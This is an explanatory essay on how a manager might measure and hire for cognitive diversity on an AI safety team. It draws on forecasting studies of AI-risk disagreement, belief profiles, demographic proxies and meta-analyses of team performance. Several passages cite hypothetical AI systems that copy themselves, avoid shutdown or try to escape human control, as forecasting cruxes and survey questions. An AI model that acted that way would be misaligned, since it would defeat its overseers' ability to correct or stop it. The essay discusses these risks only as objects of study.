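Finally, people may disagree with an argument because they have never heard it. Of the respondents who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. The survey can't show whether knowing the research changed anyone's mind. But an applicant who has studied the team's reasoning and rejects it would probably contribute a different kind of disagreement from one who hasn't heard it.

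### Conditional forecasts

Asking for probabilities makes answers more precise, and asking how those probabilities would change can reveal some of the reasons behind them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this in a Forecasting Research Institute project in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 as *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates*.

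The project had 22 participants. Eleven were skeptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI risk. For eight weeks the two groups read, made forecasts and debated each other online. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the median skeptic gave this a 0.10% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%.

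Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger question. For each possible crux, they estimated how likely the event in question was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated two measures from these estimates.

The value of information is how much a person can expect to change their mind on learning the answer to a crux. In one example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happened, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and otherwise she would lower it to 15.7%. She therefore expects her estimate to move by about 5.6 percentage points on average (0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3).

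The project used a logarithmic version, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The following formula reproduces the published figures. A change from probability *p* to probability *q* scores

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)),

using logarithms to base 10. Alice's change would score 0.0080 if the answer were yes and 0.0027 if it were no, for an average of 0.0045 when weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to her, so this crux is worth about 2% as much. That may sound low, but it was similar to the scores of the best cruxes for the concerned group.

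The value of discrimination is how much closer two people can expect their estimates to be after learning the answer to a question. The next table shows the estimates of a skeptic and a concerned participant, whom the report calls Blake and Yael. Their crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could replicate by itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

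| Situation | Blake's estimate of catastrophe | Yael's estimate of catastrophe | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| The tests find these abilities | 0.2% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| The tests do not find them | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that the tests would find dangerous abilities and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance, which the method combines into 22.2%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, about one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues, using their logarithmic measure, put the reduction at about 5%, and this was one of the best cruxes in the project. The gap shrinks only if the tests find nothing and Yael becomes less worried, while finding dangerous abilities would widen it.

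The Forecasting Research Institute points out that people who disagree this much are unlikely to have one question that would settle the matter, because if they did, they would already disagree less. The two groups were also mostly waiting for different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned participants tended to be about progress in alignment research, and those for the skeptics about lethal technologies and AI visibly seeking power. Members of a team could therefore differ more in what would change their minds than in their current estimates.

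Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether people they trusted changed their minds. The skeptics trusted superforecasters, and the concerned participants trusted well-known alignment researchers. If the nine researchers all rely on the same few experts, their nine forecasts are less independent than they appear.

Participants' beliefs changed little over the eight weeks, which is some evidence that beliefs about AI risk can persist through a lot of argument. Participants could summarize the other side's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement. Beliefs may change more easily in other disputes. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. But each skeptic in the 2023 project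 had ten fellow skeptics, whereas the engineer would be alone among nine colleagues.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups is weak evidence of how much a typical safety team disagrees. The method also takes a lot of time. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

A team could use a shorter version of the interviews in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), which asked experts and forecasters for events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate of extinction risk. Eight forecasters then rated the resulting questions. Those due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting websites. Asking each of the nine researchers for one such event would take only a few minutes.

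None of this shows whose beliefs are correct. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported on the first 38 questions to resolve from a separate tournament held in 2022. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Accuracy on the 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of existential risk. The manager can't assume that an applicant with a good forecasting record is right about the year 2100.

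Forecasts also go out of date. AI has progressed rapidly since the 2023 project, so its forecasts are a poor guide to what the same people believe in late 2026. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who answer questions roughly once a month. A manager could ask team members the same questions every few months to see whether their disagreements last.

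### Reasoning extracted from text

People can give the same probability for different reasons, which their arguments may show. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to compare guests' arguments in interviews from April 2018 to March 2026 on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview series that often covers AI.

Two models summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke each summary into conclusions and supporting premises. A third model checked and combined the results. The models labeled each premise as a fact about the present or past, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find pairs of premises that could not both be true. Koçak and colleagues call a disagreement a "root" if it would remain even after the two people settled their other disagreements.

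For existential risk, the models found 7,526 pairs of arguments with incompatible conclusions. The table shows the main underlying sources of these disagreements. The small remainder came from differences over definitions.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
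| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about what will happen or what causes what. One example compares Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks the risks are manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that controlling superintelligent AI is impossible in the long run. The models found seven disagreements, of which three were roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace;
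- whether well-behaved AI systems could stop dangerous ones;
- whether the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a risk that allows no second chance.

Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, so a questionnaire about values could miss most of what divides them.

To test the method, two doctoral students extracted arguments from 30 of the summaries, then reviewed the 200 arguments that the models had extracted from the same summaries. Both students accepted 196 without reservation, and neither found anything invented. This is good evidence that the extracted arguments match the summaries, but weaker evidence for the percentages in the table, because the students did not check how the models later compared the arguments and classified the disagreements.

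The method also covers only what people say in public. Koçak and colleagues note that this may differ from the private reasoning that led to an opinion. A guest might leave out an embarrassing reason, or choose an argument because it is easy to follow. For 76% of conclusions, the models supplied at least one unstated premise by assuming that the speaker's argument was coherent. That assumption could make people's reasoning look more coherent than it is.

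Podcast guests are mostly prominent people with practiced opinions, while a junior applicant may have published nothing about AI risk. A small team doesn't need the software. The manager could ask each of the nine researchers to write a page on which AI risk matters most and why, and could then mark where their causal claims and forecasts conflict. People will probably be more candid if they know who will read the page and that it won't affect their pay.

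### Guessing what colleagues believe

Asking one well-connected researcher what the others think would save the manager time, but the survey by Berg and colleagues suggests that this would work for only some beliefs. The alignment researchers surveyed misjudged how soon others expected artificial general intelligence.

Respondents were good at predicting which research directions others considered promising, correctly guessing that colleagues were most enthusiastic about testing AI models and studying their internal workings. They were much worse at predicting some other views. They overestimated by about 2.5 times how much the community valued high intelligence, and underestimated how much it valued a strong work ethic and the ability to collaborate. They also thought most colleagues saw safety research as incompatible with making AI more capable, when most did not.

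One possible explanation is that researchers see which projects their colleagues choose but rarely hear the assumptions behind those choices. If the manager asks the nine to guess the team's average answer as well as give their own views, the results would show whether they already disagree in ways they haven't noticed.

### A belief profile

The manager could combine these methods in a short list of questions, which together give each person a belief profile. The four below are invented examples. They ask for forecasts and causal claims, since disagreements about existential risk seem to be concentrated there. Each person gives the probability that:

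1. AI will be better at scientific research than the best human scientists by 2035 ("superhuman science");
2. such an AI, if someone built it, would try to escape human control ("escape attempt");
3. people would stop it in time if it tried ("stopped in time");
4. people will deliberately use AI to kill at least 10,000 others by 2035 ("misuse").

For comparison, each person also estimates P(doom), here the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The engineer and three of the nine researchers might give these answers.

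| Person | Superhuman science | Escape attempt | Stopped in time | Misuse | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 80% | 60% | 40% | 5% | 20% |
| Researcher B | 70% | 60% | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| Researcher C | 80% | 50% | 40% | 15% | 25% |
| Engineer | 80% | 10% | 80% | 55% | 20% |

The manager calculates the distance between two people by averaging the differences between their answers to the four questions. Researcher A and the engineer differ by 0, 50, 40 and 50 points, so the distance between them is 35. This is the pairwise difference that Dawson prefers for measuring separation, applied to several questions.

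| Pair | Distance on the four questions | Difference in P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 10 |
| A and C | 5 | 5 |
| B and C | 10 | 15 |
| Engineer and A | 35 | 0 |
| Engineer and B | 35 | 10 |
| Engineer and C | 30 | 5 |

Adding the engineer to the three researchers raises the average distance between two people from about 7 points to 20 on the four questions, but lowers it from 10 points to 7.5 on P(doom). A manager who looked only at P(doom) would conclude that the engineer made the group more alike, even though the engineer worries about misuse and the other three worry about losing control of AI.

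P(doom) also hides differences in timing. By the end of the 2023 project, the concerned participants' median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 150 times the skeptics'. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the concerned group's median was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about timing.

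A single probability also doesn't describe the evidence behind it. One researcher might answer 10% after weighing strong evidence on both sides, and another because there is hardly any evidence. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, recommends also asking how strong the evidence for a risk is and how strong the evidence against it is. The manager could add both questions to the profile.

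The choice of questions affects the distances as much as people's beliefs do. Asking three questions about misuse instead of one would move the engineer further from the others, even if nobody's beliefs changed. The manager could use MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for which 272 experts assessed 24 types of risk, to check whether the questions leave out an important one. Differences in percentage points are misleading for very unlikely events, because 0.1% and 1% are less than a point apart although one is ten times the other. Comparing the logarithms of the odds would solve this.

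Nobody has tested the reliability of these four questions. The manager could estimate it by asking the nine researchers to answer them again a month later without seeing their first answers. If a typical answer changes by 10 points, the distances between A, B and C may be noise, but the engineer's distance from them would still be too large to be noise. This comparison assumes the engineer answered as honestly as the researchers did.

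## Whether demographic characteristics indicate how people think

A belief questionnaire takes time and depends on honest answers, but the manager can usually guess an applicant's gender and approximate age within seconds of meeting them. If those characteristics indicated how people think, the manager could add cognitive diversity by hiring someone visibly different from the nine people already on the team. Researchers have tested whether demographic characteristics indicate how people think by comparing them with measured attitudes and beliefs.

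### Hospital units, bakeries and student teams

Harrison, Price and Bell (1998), in *Beyond Relational Demography*, surveyed 39 units of a hospital and the deli-bakery sections of 32 grocery stores. They measured surface-level diversity by age, sex and ethnicity, and deep-level diversity by how much members of a group differed in job satisfaction and commitment to the organization. They also asked how cohesive each group was and how long its members had been in their jobs.

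The table shows how two kinds of diversity correlated with cohesion in the half of the groups whose members had spent less time in their jobs and in the other half.

| Differences within the group | Newer groups | Longer-established groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | −0.27 | 0.04 |
| Overall job satisfaction | 0.05 | −0.50 |

Among the newer groups, those with a more even mix of men and women were less cohesive. Among the longer-established groups, the sex mix hardly mattered, but groups were much less cohesive if their members disagreed about how good the job was. Harrison and colleagues think that people first judge colleagues by appearance, then replace those judgments with what they learn about them. However, they surveyed each group only once, so they compared different groups rather than following the same ones over time. They also used a looser standard of statistical significance than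 usual, and the result for sex would not have met the usual one.

In the same data, groups with more visible differences did not consistently have more varied attitudes. The 12 correlations between the two kinds of diversity ranged from −0.25 to 0.29. Groups with more varied ages and ethnic backgrounds were slightly more alike in their commitment.

Harrison, Price and colleagues (2002), in *Time, Teams, and Task Performance*, followed 144 teams of business students through projects lasting 9 to 14 weeks. The teams averaged four members, which is closer to the size of a research team. Before joining a team, students answered questions about their conscientiousness, their values, whether the project was worthwhile and how much they needed a good grade. The researchers compared the spread of answers in each team with its diversity in age, sex, ethnicity and marital status. None of the 16 correlations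 was statistically significant, which with 144 teams means that each was between about −0.16 and 0.16.

Five to seven weeks into the semester, students rated how different their teammates seemed. Their impressions of deep-level diversity reflected real differences in attitudes to the project, but not in values or conscientiousness. Teams that perceived more surface-level or deep-level differences got along less well at the end of the semester, and the link was over twice as strong for deep-level differences. The more a team had worked together, the less perceived surface-level differences mattered and the more perceived deep-level differences did.

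Safety researchers also disagree about whether projects are worthwhile, so that part of the result may carry over to them. The rest is less certain to apply, because job satisfaction and the need for a good grade are attitudes to work, and a characteristic that doesn't predict them could still predict opinions about AI.

### Managers' beliefs compared with their characteristics

In *Measuring beliefs* (1997), Lívia Markóczy tested whether demographic characteristics predict beliefs about strategy among 91 managers. She found that some of the characteristics researchers most often cite were related to what the managers believed, but argued that this did not justify using the characteristics as substitutes for the beliefs.

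Markóczy's essay *From demography to cognitive measurements* discusses a study of managers at five companies in Hungary that Western firms had recently acquired. Markóczy interviewed the managers to map what each thought caused what in the business, then compared the maps to see whether the Americans, the women or the engineers, for example, saw the strategic issues alike. The relationship between such characteristics and the managers' beliefs was "extremely weak".

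The same maps showed a strong relationship with whether a manager belonged to the part of the company that the new strategy favored, which makes a poor measure a less likely explanation for the weak relationship with demographic characteristics. Markóczy (2000), in *National Culture and Strategic Change in Belief Formation*, reports that belonging to the favored part had a greater effect than all the other individual characteristics, including nationality. Similarly, if an AI safety organization were expanding one line of research, the people working on it could come to agree about strategy, whatever their backgrounds.

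Markóczy came to think that the mapping method, which took about 90 minutes per person, was not worth the effort. Researchers who used demographic proxies mostly wanted to know fairly simple things, such as what executives thought mattered most to the company's success, and could have found out with a questionnaire.

Markóczy also acknowledges that researchers have found links between the demographics of top teams and what their companies do, and that these links need explaining if demographics reveal so little about beliefs. In *The Black Box of Organizational Demography*, Lawrence (1997) had criticized the usual explanations. For example, researchers who find that diverse groups lose more members may say that diversity makes communication harder, which causes conflict, which makes people leave. If they have measured only diversity and departures, the steps in between are a guess. Lawrence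 showed that a single demographic result can fit several theories that contradict one another, and that earlier research gave these theories only weak support.

Suppose AI safety teams with more women published better research. This could be because the women held beliefs that the men lacked, because mixed teams discussed evidence more carefully, or because well-run organizations both attracted more women and published better papers. The first explanation would be a reason to hire for those beliefs, which some men also hold. The third would give no reason to expect that changing who is on a team would improve its papers.

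Priem, Lyon and Dess (1999) objected, in *Inherent Limitations of Demographic Proxies in Top Management Team Heterogeneity Research*, that using demographic measures sacrifices validity for reliability. In the grocery store data, for example, employees' reports of their age correlated at 0.99 with company records, so the measure had almost no error, but even an exact age does not measure what someone thinks.

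### From a group average to one applicant

Even when two groups do differ on average, the difference may be of little help in judging one person. Suppose women average half a standard deviation higher than men on a scale of concern about AI misuse, in a population with equal numbers of each. By the standards of psychology, that is a medium-sized difference. With equal groups, a standardized difference *d* corresponds to a correlation of

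*d* ÷ √(*d*² + 4).

For *d* = 0.5, the correlation is 0.5 ÷ √4.25, or about 0.24. Its square, about 6%, is the share of individual variation that gender accounts for. The other 94% is variation among women and among men.

A manager who assumed that every woman was more concerned than average and every man less concerned would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.80 would account for 80% of the variation in people's actual concern, compared with 6% for gender.

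As calculated earlier, a tenth member widens the team's spread only if their score is more than about 1.05 standard deviations from the team's average. If the nine current researchers are all men with typical men's opinions, about 35% of women would be that far from the average, compared with about 29% of men. Choosing a woman at random rather than a man would therefore improve the manager's chances of widening the spread by about six percentage points.

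Small differences between men and women on many beliefs can together make it easier to guess someone's gender from their beliefs, but they don't put a woman and a man much further apart than two people of the same gender. If men and women differed by 0.5 standard deviations on each of 20 unrelated beliefs, a woman and a man would be only about 6% further apart, on average, than two women or two men, because people of the same gender also differ on all 20.

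The same difference can matter a lot to a whole field. Suppose the people who want to work on misuse are those who score at least one standard deviation above the men's average. That group would include 16% of men and 31% of women. The table compares a field of 600 people, roughly the size of technical AI safety in 2025, with a team of ten.

| Expected number who want to work on misuse | 10% women | 50% women |
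|---|---|---|
| Field of 600 | 104 | 140 |
| Team of ten | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The field would gain 36 people interested in misuse, enough to staff several research groups, while the team's expected gain is less than one person. A funder deciding where to advertise fellowships could therefore reasonably consider a group average that the manager should ignore when comparing two applicants.

Nationality may be a stronger proxy than gender for some values. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) combined 558 studies of cultural values in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* and found that about 80% of the variation was within countries. The other 20% is over three times the share in the gender example. But if country accounts for 20% of the variation, the typical spread of values within a country is about 89% of the spread in the whole sample, so learning someone's nationality removes only about a tenth of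 the uncertainty about their values. Nationality may reveal less in AI safety, where people from many countries have chosen the same unusual career and often read the same papers.

### Gender, age and personality among AI researchers

AE Studio compared the opinions of men and women in its 2024 survey of alignment researchers. Women were slightly less likely to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI instead of coexisting with it. They were also more likely to want a more multidisciplinary field, and slightly less likely to think alignment researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics or engineering. Partly because of these differences, AE Studio suggests that the field try to recruit more well-qualified women.

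The survey's sample is too small to establish how large the differences are. It had about 125 respondents, with almost nine men for every woman, so it probably included about a dozen women. The margin of error for a standardized difference between groups of that size is about ±0.6, so the survey could easily miss a true difference of 0.5 or make a trivial difference look large.

Larger surveys that asked broader questions have found clearer differences than the one in the worked example. The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* and found that 63% of the men, but only 36% of the women, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. But someone who guessed that every man was positive and every woman was not would still be wrong about more than a third of the experts. The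 question was also about AI's overall effect, and two people who both expect a good effect may disagree completely about which safety research to do.

Age seems to be less informative. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) analyzed interviews with 97 AI researchers who had each considered two arguments for concern: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Neither age nor working in industry instead of a university made much difference to whether researchers found the arguments valid. But a separate 2022 survey that Gates also examined suggested that people early in their careers and those in industry were more worried.

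Professional characteristics indicated researchers' views somewhat better than demographic ones did. Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37), and those who rejected them tended to have less-cited work. Specialists in reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, seemed more sympathetic to the arguments than average, but Gates calls the comparisons between specialties chaotic and advises against trusting them. Gates tested many relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the other relationships may also be due to chance.

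Psychological measures can also predict beliefs. AE Studio found that respondents' scores for personality and moral values predicted their positions on AI alignment questions better than chance. Of these scores, how much someone valued liberty best predicted whether they supported pausing or drastically slowing AI development.

For *Differences in Psychologists' Cognitive Traits Are Associated with Scientific Divides*, Sulik and colleagues (2025) surveyed 7,973 researchers about their positions on open questions in psychology and measured traits such as tolerance for ambiguity. Psychologists with different traits tended to take different positions, and the researchers also found this connection in their publications. This suggests that researchers in one discipline can disagree partly because they think differently, which a measure of training alone would miss. The evidence is correlational,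 though, and working for years in one school of thought might also change how a person answers a question about ambiguity.

Traits may be most useful to the manager for estimating how an applicant will respond to questions that nobody has asked yet.

### Experience and visible difference

The social scientist Scott Page argues in *The Diversity Bonus* (2017) that someone's demographic characteristics might be connected to knowledge the team needs, even if they don't reveal the person's general opinions. People's identities affect their experiences, which can teach them facts and ways of approaching problems. Whether this helps depends on the task. A researcher who grew up speaking Yoruba could notice that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Yoruba. The same background would probably not help with a proof about how an algorithm behaves.

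A manager who knows what the team is missing can ask for it directly. An advertisement for a Yoruba speaker would reach qualified people of any nationality and leave out Nigerians who don't speak the language. Page's argument is stronger when nobody on the team knows what is missing. Nine people who have never lived under heavy state surveillance might not think to ask applicants about it, and might never learn what they had overlooked. Hiring from varied backgrounds makes such discoveries somewhat more likely, although the manager can't tell in advance which hire will lead to a discovery.

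Demographic differences can also affect who a team knows. *How to make the team* points out that people often form their strongest working relationships with others like themselves, especially if the shared characteristic matters to them. Where this tendency is strong, a demographically mixed team may have contacts in more parts of the organization.

There is also some evidence that visible differences affect a discussion even when the person who looks different has nothing different to say. In *When surface and deep-level diversity collide*, Phillips and Loyd (2006) put 87 undergraduates into groups of three to decide which of three companies a firm should buy. Two members of each group received information favoring Company B, and the third received information favoring Company A, which was the best choice given everything the members knew.

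Students wore color-coded name tags showing whether they lived on the north or south side of campus, a difference chosen to be unimportant. In some groups, all three students lived on the same side. In the others, one of the two students who favored Company B lived on the opposite side from the rest of the group. The student who lived on a different side therefore never held the minority opinion.

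After excluding groups whose members had not formed the expected opinions, the researchers had 21 groups to compare.

| Average result | Everyone from the same side | One person from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| How accepting the group seemed to the dissenter (1–9) | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Dissenter's share of speaking time | 30% | 46% |
| Dissenter's confidence, as rated by observers (1–7) | 3.7 | 4.4 |
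| Length of discussion | 8.3 minutes | 13.3 minutes |

Phillips and Loyd attribute this to people's expectations. Someone who expects disagreement may find it less awkward to disagree. A separate group of students expected slightly more agreement about the companies from people on their own side of campus, although the side had nothing to do with the decision. In another study, 112 business students imagined disagreeing with two colleagues. They expected to be less irritated if one was a medical student than if both were business students.

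The longer discussions did not lead to significantly better decisions. Only five of the 21 groups chose Company A, and the two kinds of group did not differ significantly in how often they chose it or how much information they discussed. With so few groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In another information-sharing task, however, Phillips, Northcraft and Neale found that visibly diverse groups generally outperformed uniform ones.

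These results matter most for the engineer who disagrees with the nine about risk. On a team where everyone seems alike, the nine may be surprised and annoyed by the disagreement, and the engineer may soon stop raising the subject. A visibly different colleague could make that less likely, even one who agrees with the nine about everything. But the students knew each other for less than an hour, and the hospital and student-team studies suggest that visible differences matter less the longer people work together, so the engineer would probably benefit most in the first few months. Nobody has tested whether one such colleague has the same effect in a team of ten as in a group of three.

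## Whether measured cognitive diversity predicts team performance

The manager has so far assumed that a team whose members think differently will do better work. The best-known argument for this comes from a computer model in Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In the model, a team of randomly chosen problem solvers outperformed a team of the individually best solvers.

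### The argument from problem solving

In Hong and Page's model, a problem is a ring of 2,000 possible answers, each with a random value. A problem solver is a program with three numbers, such as 3, 7 and 12. It checks the answer three places ahead and moves there if that answer is better, then does the same at seven and twelve places, and repeats until none of the three steps finds an improvement. In a team, the next program starts where the last one stopped.

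Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation with teams of nine on 1,000 problems. The random team did better than the team of the best individuals on 97.6% of the problems, although its average score was only about 2% higher. The best individuals tended to have similar numbers, so they got stuck in the same places. On one problem, all of the top nine used both 4 and 12.

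Hong and Page also offered a theorem. It assumes that every problem solver sometimes gets stuck, that another can always find an improvement when one is stuck, and that one solver is better than all the others. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem does little more than restate these assumptions. If solvers are drawn from six different programs, fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, which together always find the best answer. The best fifty of 10,000 draws will almost certainly all be copies of the top program, which in the model get stuck exactly where a single copy does, whereas an employer's best fifty applicants would be different people.

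Thompson also argued that the simulation shows the value of randomness, because teams with the highest possible diversity score did worse than typical random teams. Grim and colleagues reply that the score measures diversity poorly. It treats the programs (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they use the same three numbers. Teams they built to cover as many different numbers as possible beat the random ones.

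A more serious limitation is that skill in the original model doesn't carry over from one problem to the next, so the top problem solvers are mostly lucky. When Grim and colleagues gave neighboring answers similar values, the same solvers did well on problem after problem, and teams of top solvers slightly outperformed random teams. Random teams regained the lead when solvers had a wider range of steps to choose from, while smaller team sizes gave teams of top solvers the advantage. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) offers a theorem in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that Hong and Page's models can't provide reliable evidence of when either one outperforms the other.

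Skill at running AI experiments presumably carries over between projects, which favors hiring for ability. But the model also assumes that everyone agrees on which of two answers is better. The engineer who thinks the nine are worried about the wrong risk disagrees with them about which answers are better, so the model is a poor guide to whether hiring the engineer would help.

### The average across 615 reports

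The most comprehensive evidence on real teams is a meta-analysis by Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*. It was a registered report, meaning a journal accepted the plan before systematic data collection began. The researchers searched in 13 languages and found 615 reports with 2,638 usable correlations. They left out most student teams, and studies that only asked members how different they felt.

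| Type of diversity | Number of correlations | Average correlation with performance | 95% confidence interval | Range for 80% of correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 1,105 | 0.014 | 0.001 to 0.026 | −0.18 to 0.21 |
| Cognitive | 747 | 0.020 | 0.001 to 0.039 | −0.17 to 0.21 |
| Job-related | 786 | 0.042 | 0.025 to 0.058 | −0.15 to 0.23 |

All three average correlations are positive but well below 0.1, the smallest correlation that Wallrich and colleagues had decided in advance would matter.

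The "cognitive" category here is mostly education. About 32% of its correlations concern level of education and 28% the type of degree, while the rest include values, personality and intelligence. Level of education is a vertical difference, which may hinder teams more than it helps them. Functional background counts as job-related, so the accident investigator's difference and the economist's fall under separate headings. Cognitive style and beliefs about the team's subject have no separate estimates. The average correlation of 0.020 is therefore based mostly on proxies for cognitive diversity.

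When estimated separately, variety in degrees, job functions, tenure, gender and nationality had small positive correlations with performance. Differences in age, ethnicity, educational level and values had no clear relationship with it. The estimates for personality and intelligence were too uncertain to rule out a correlation of 0.1 or more.

The last column of the table shows how much the results vary. If the correlations for cognitive diversity follow a bell curve, about 30% are above 0.1 and about 20% are below −0.1. Surprisingly, nearly all of this variation was between individual results, including results from the same teams, as when a study measured two kinds of diversity or two outcomes. Hardly any was between one set of teams and another. A manager should therefore consider which kind of diversity to seek, and for what purpose, at least as carefully as whether the team is the kind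 that benefits from diversity.

Wallrich and colleagues found little sign that journals' preference for striking results had inflated the averages. For cognitive diversity, larger studies reported more positive correlations than smaller ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. But for demographic diversity, only about a third of the expected number of significant negative correlations had been published, so that average may be slightly too high. Studies that set out to test the effect of diversity reported stronger relationships than studies that only listed it among other variables, so reading only papers about diversity gives an exaggerated impression.

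### Where the correlation is larger

Cognitive and job-related diversity correlated more positively with performance when tasks were complex. Wallrich and colleagues judged complexity by the education or expertise a task requires, which put professional sports in the same category as scientific work. Across all types of diversity, the average correlation was 0.056 for creative and innovative outcomes and 0.020 for other outcomes.

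Cognitive diversity had a less positive relationship with performance in more collectivist countries, which put more weight on the group than on the individual. For diversity in general, the relationship was less positive in countries with high "power distance", where people more readily accept unequal authority. Wallrich and colleagues suggest that people contribute different perspectives more easily when a team shares authority. That fits the worry about a famous leader surrounded by recent graduates, but a national average is weak evidence about any one team.

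None of the conditions chosen in advance explained as much as 5% of the variation, and too few studies had recorded whether members felt safe speaking up. Joshi and Roh (2009) found a larger role for context in an earlier meta-analysis, *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research*. The effects doubled or tripled when they took industry, occupation and team type into account. But their average effect for differences in education, function and tenure was 0.04, so even tripling it gives only 0.12.

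A straight-line correlation would also miss a benefit that peaks at moderate diversity, as Aggarwal and colleagues found for cognitive style. Of the 534 English-language reports, only 33 tested for a curved relationship, and only one of those properly checked whether performance fell at high diversity.

### Personality, values and conflict

*The Relationship Between Team Deep‐Level Diversity and Team Performance* (Triana, Kim and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to measuring how people think. This meta-analysis of 24,425 teams covers only differences in personality, values and culture. According to Wallrich and colleagues, it found essentially no direct correlation between these differences and performance (−0.01). More diverse teams had slightly more conflict (0.14), slightly worse teamwork (−0.13) and less shared confidence and cohesion (−0.09).

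Some personality differences may do more harm. In a meta-analysis by Peeters and colleagues (2006) of 28 results, teams whose members varied more in conscientiousness performed worse (−0.24). The applicant who plans experiments weeks ahead is probably also more conscientious than the nine, so hiring them could widen the team's spread. It might also raise the team's average conscientiousness, which is a separate effect.

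### Can gains and losses cancel out?

A common explanation for these small averages is that the two effects in the model Dawson cites, more information and more division into "us" and "them", offset each other. Suppose diversity has a correlation of 0.3 with both conflict and useful discussion, and that a one-standard-deviation increase in discussion raises performance by 0.3 standard deviations while the same increase in conflict lowers it by 0.3. The gain and the loss are each 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the overall correlation is zero. A manager who could prevent the conflict would keep the gain. In the model, the two effects also interact, because people who distrust a colleague may not listen to them.

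Evidence for the gain is weak. *It's about the process, not the product* (Traylor, Dinh and colleagues, 2024) combined 406 results from 38,304 teams. It found more division into "us" and "them" in demographically diverse teams, but no support for a link between demographic diversity and "information elaboration", which means exchanging, discussing and combining what members know.

*Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance*, by Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor, tested the cancelling explanation directly with 218 studies. It included differences in function, education and experience as well as gender, age and ethnicity. If two strong effects were cancelling out, diversity should have been clearly related to both discussion and division. It found only one link, a weak one between ethnic diversity and less information elaboration.

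This may not be a fair test of the interaction, though. Reinert, Buengeler and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects*, reviewed 172 studies and found that researchers widely accept that social and informational effects interact, but often don't measure them in a way that fits this idea. Most studies also treated these effects as fixed, although trust and discussion change as people work together. The effects could still be cancelling each other out, but the manager shouldn't assume that a good team-building exercise would reveal a large hidden benefit.

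### What the numbers mean for one hire

If diversity and performance correlate at 0.1, a team one standard deviation more diverse than average would, on average, perform 0.1 standard deviations better. That would move it from the 50th percentile of teams to about the 54th. At 0.020, the average correlation for cognitive diversity, it would move to about the 51st.

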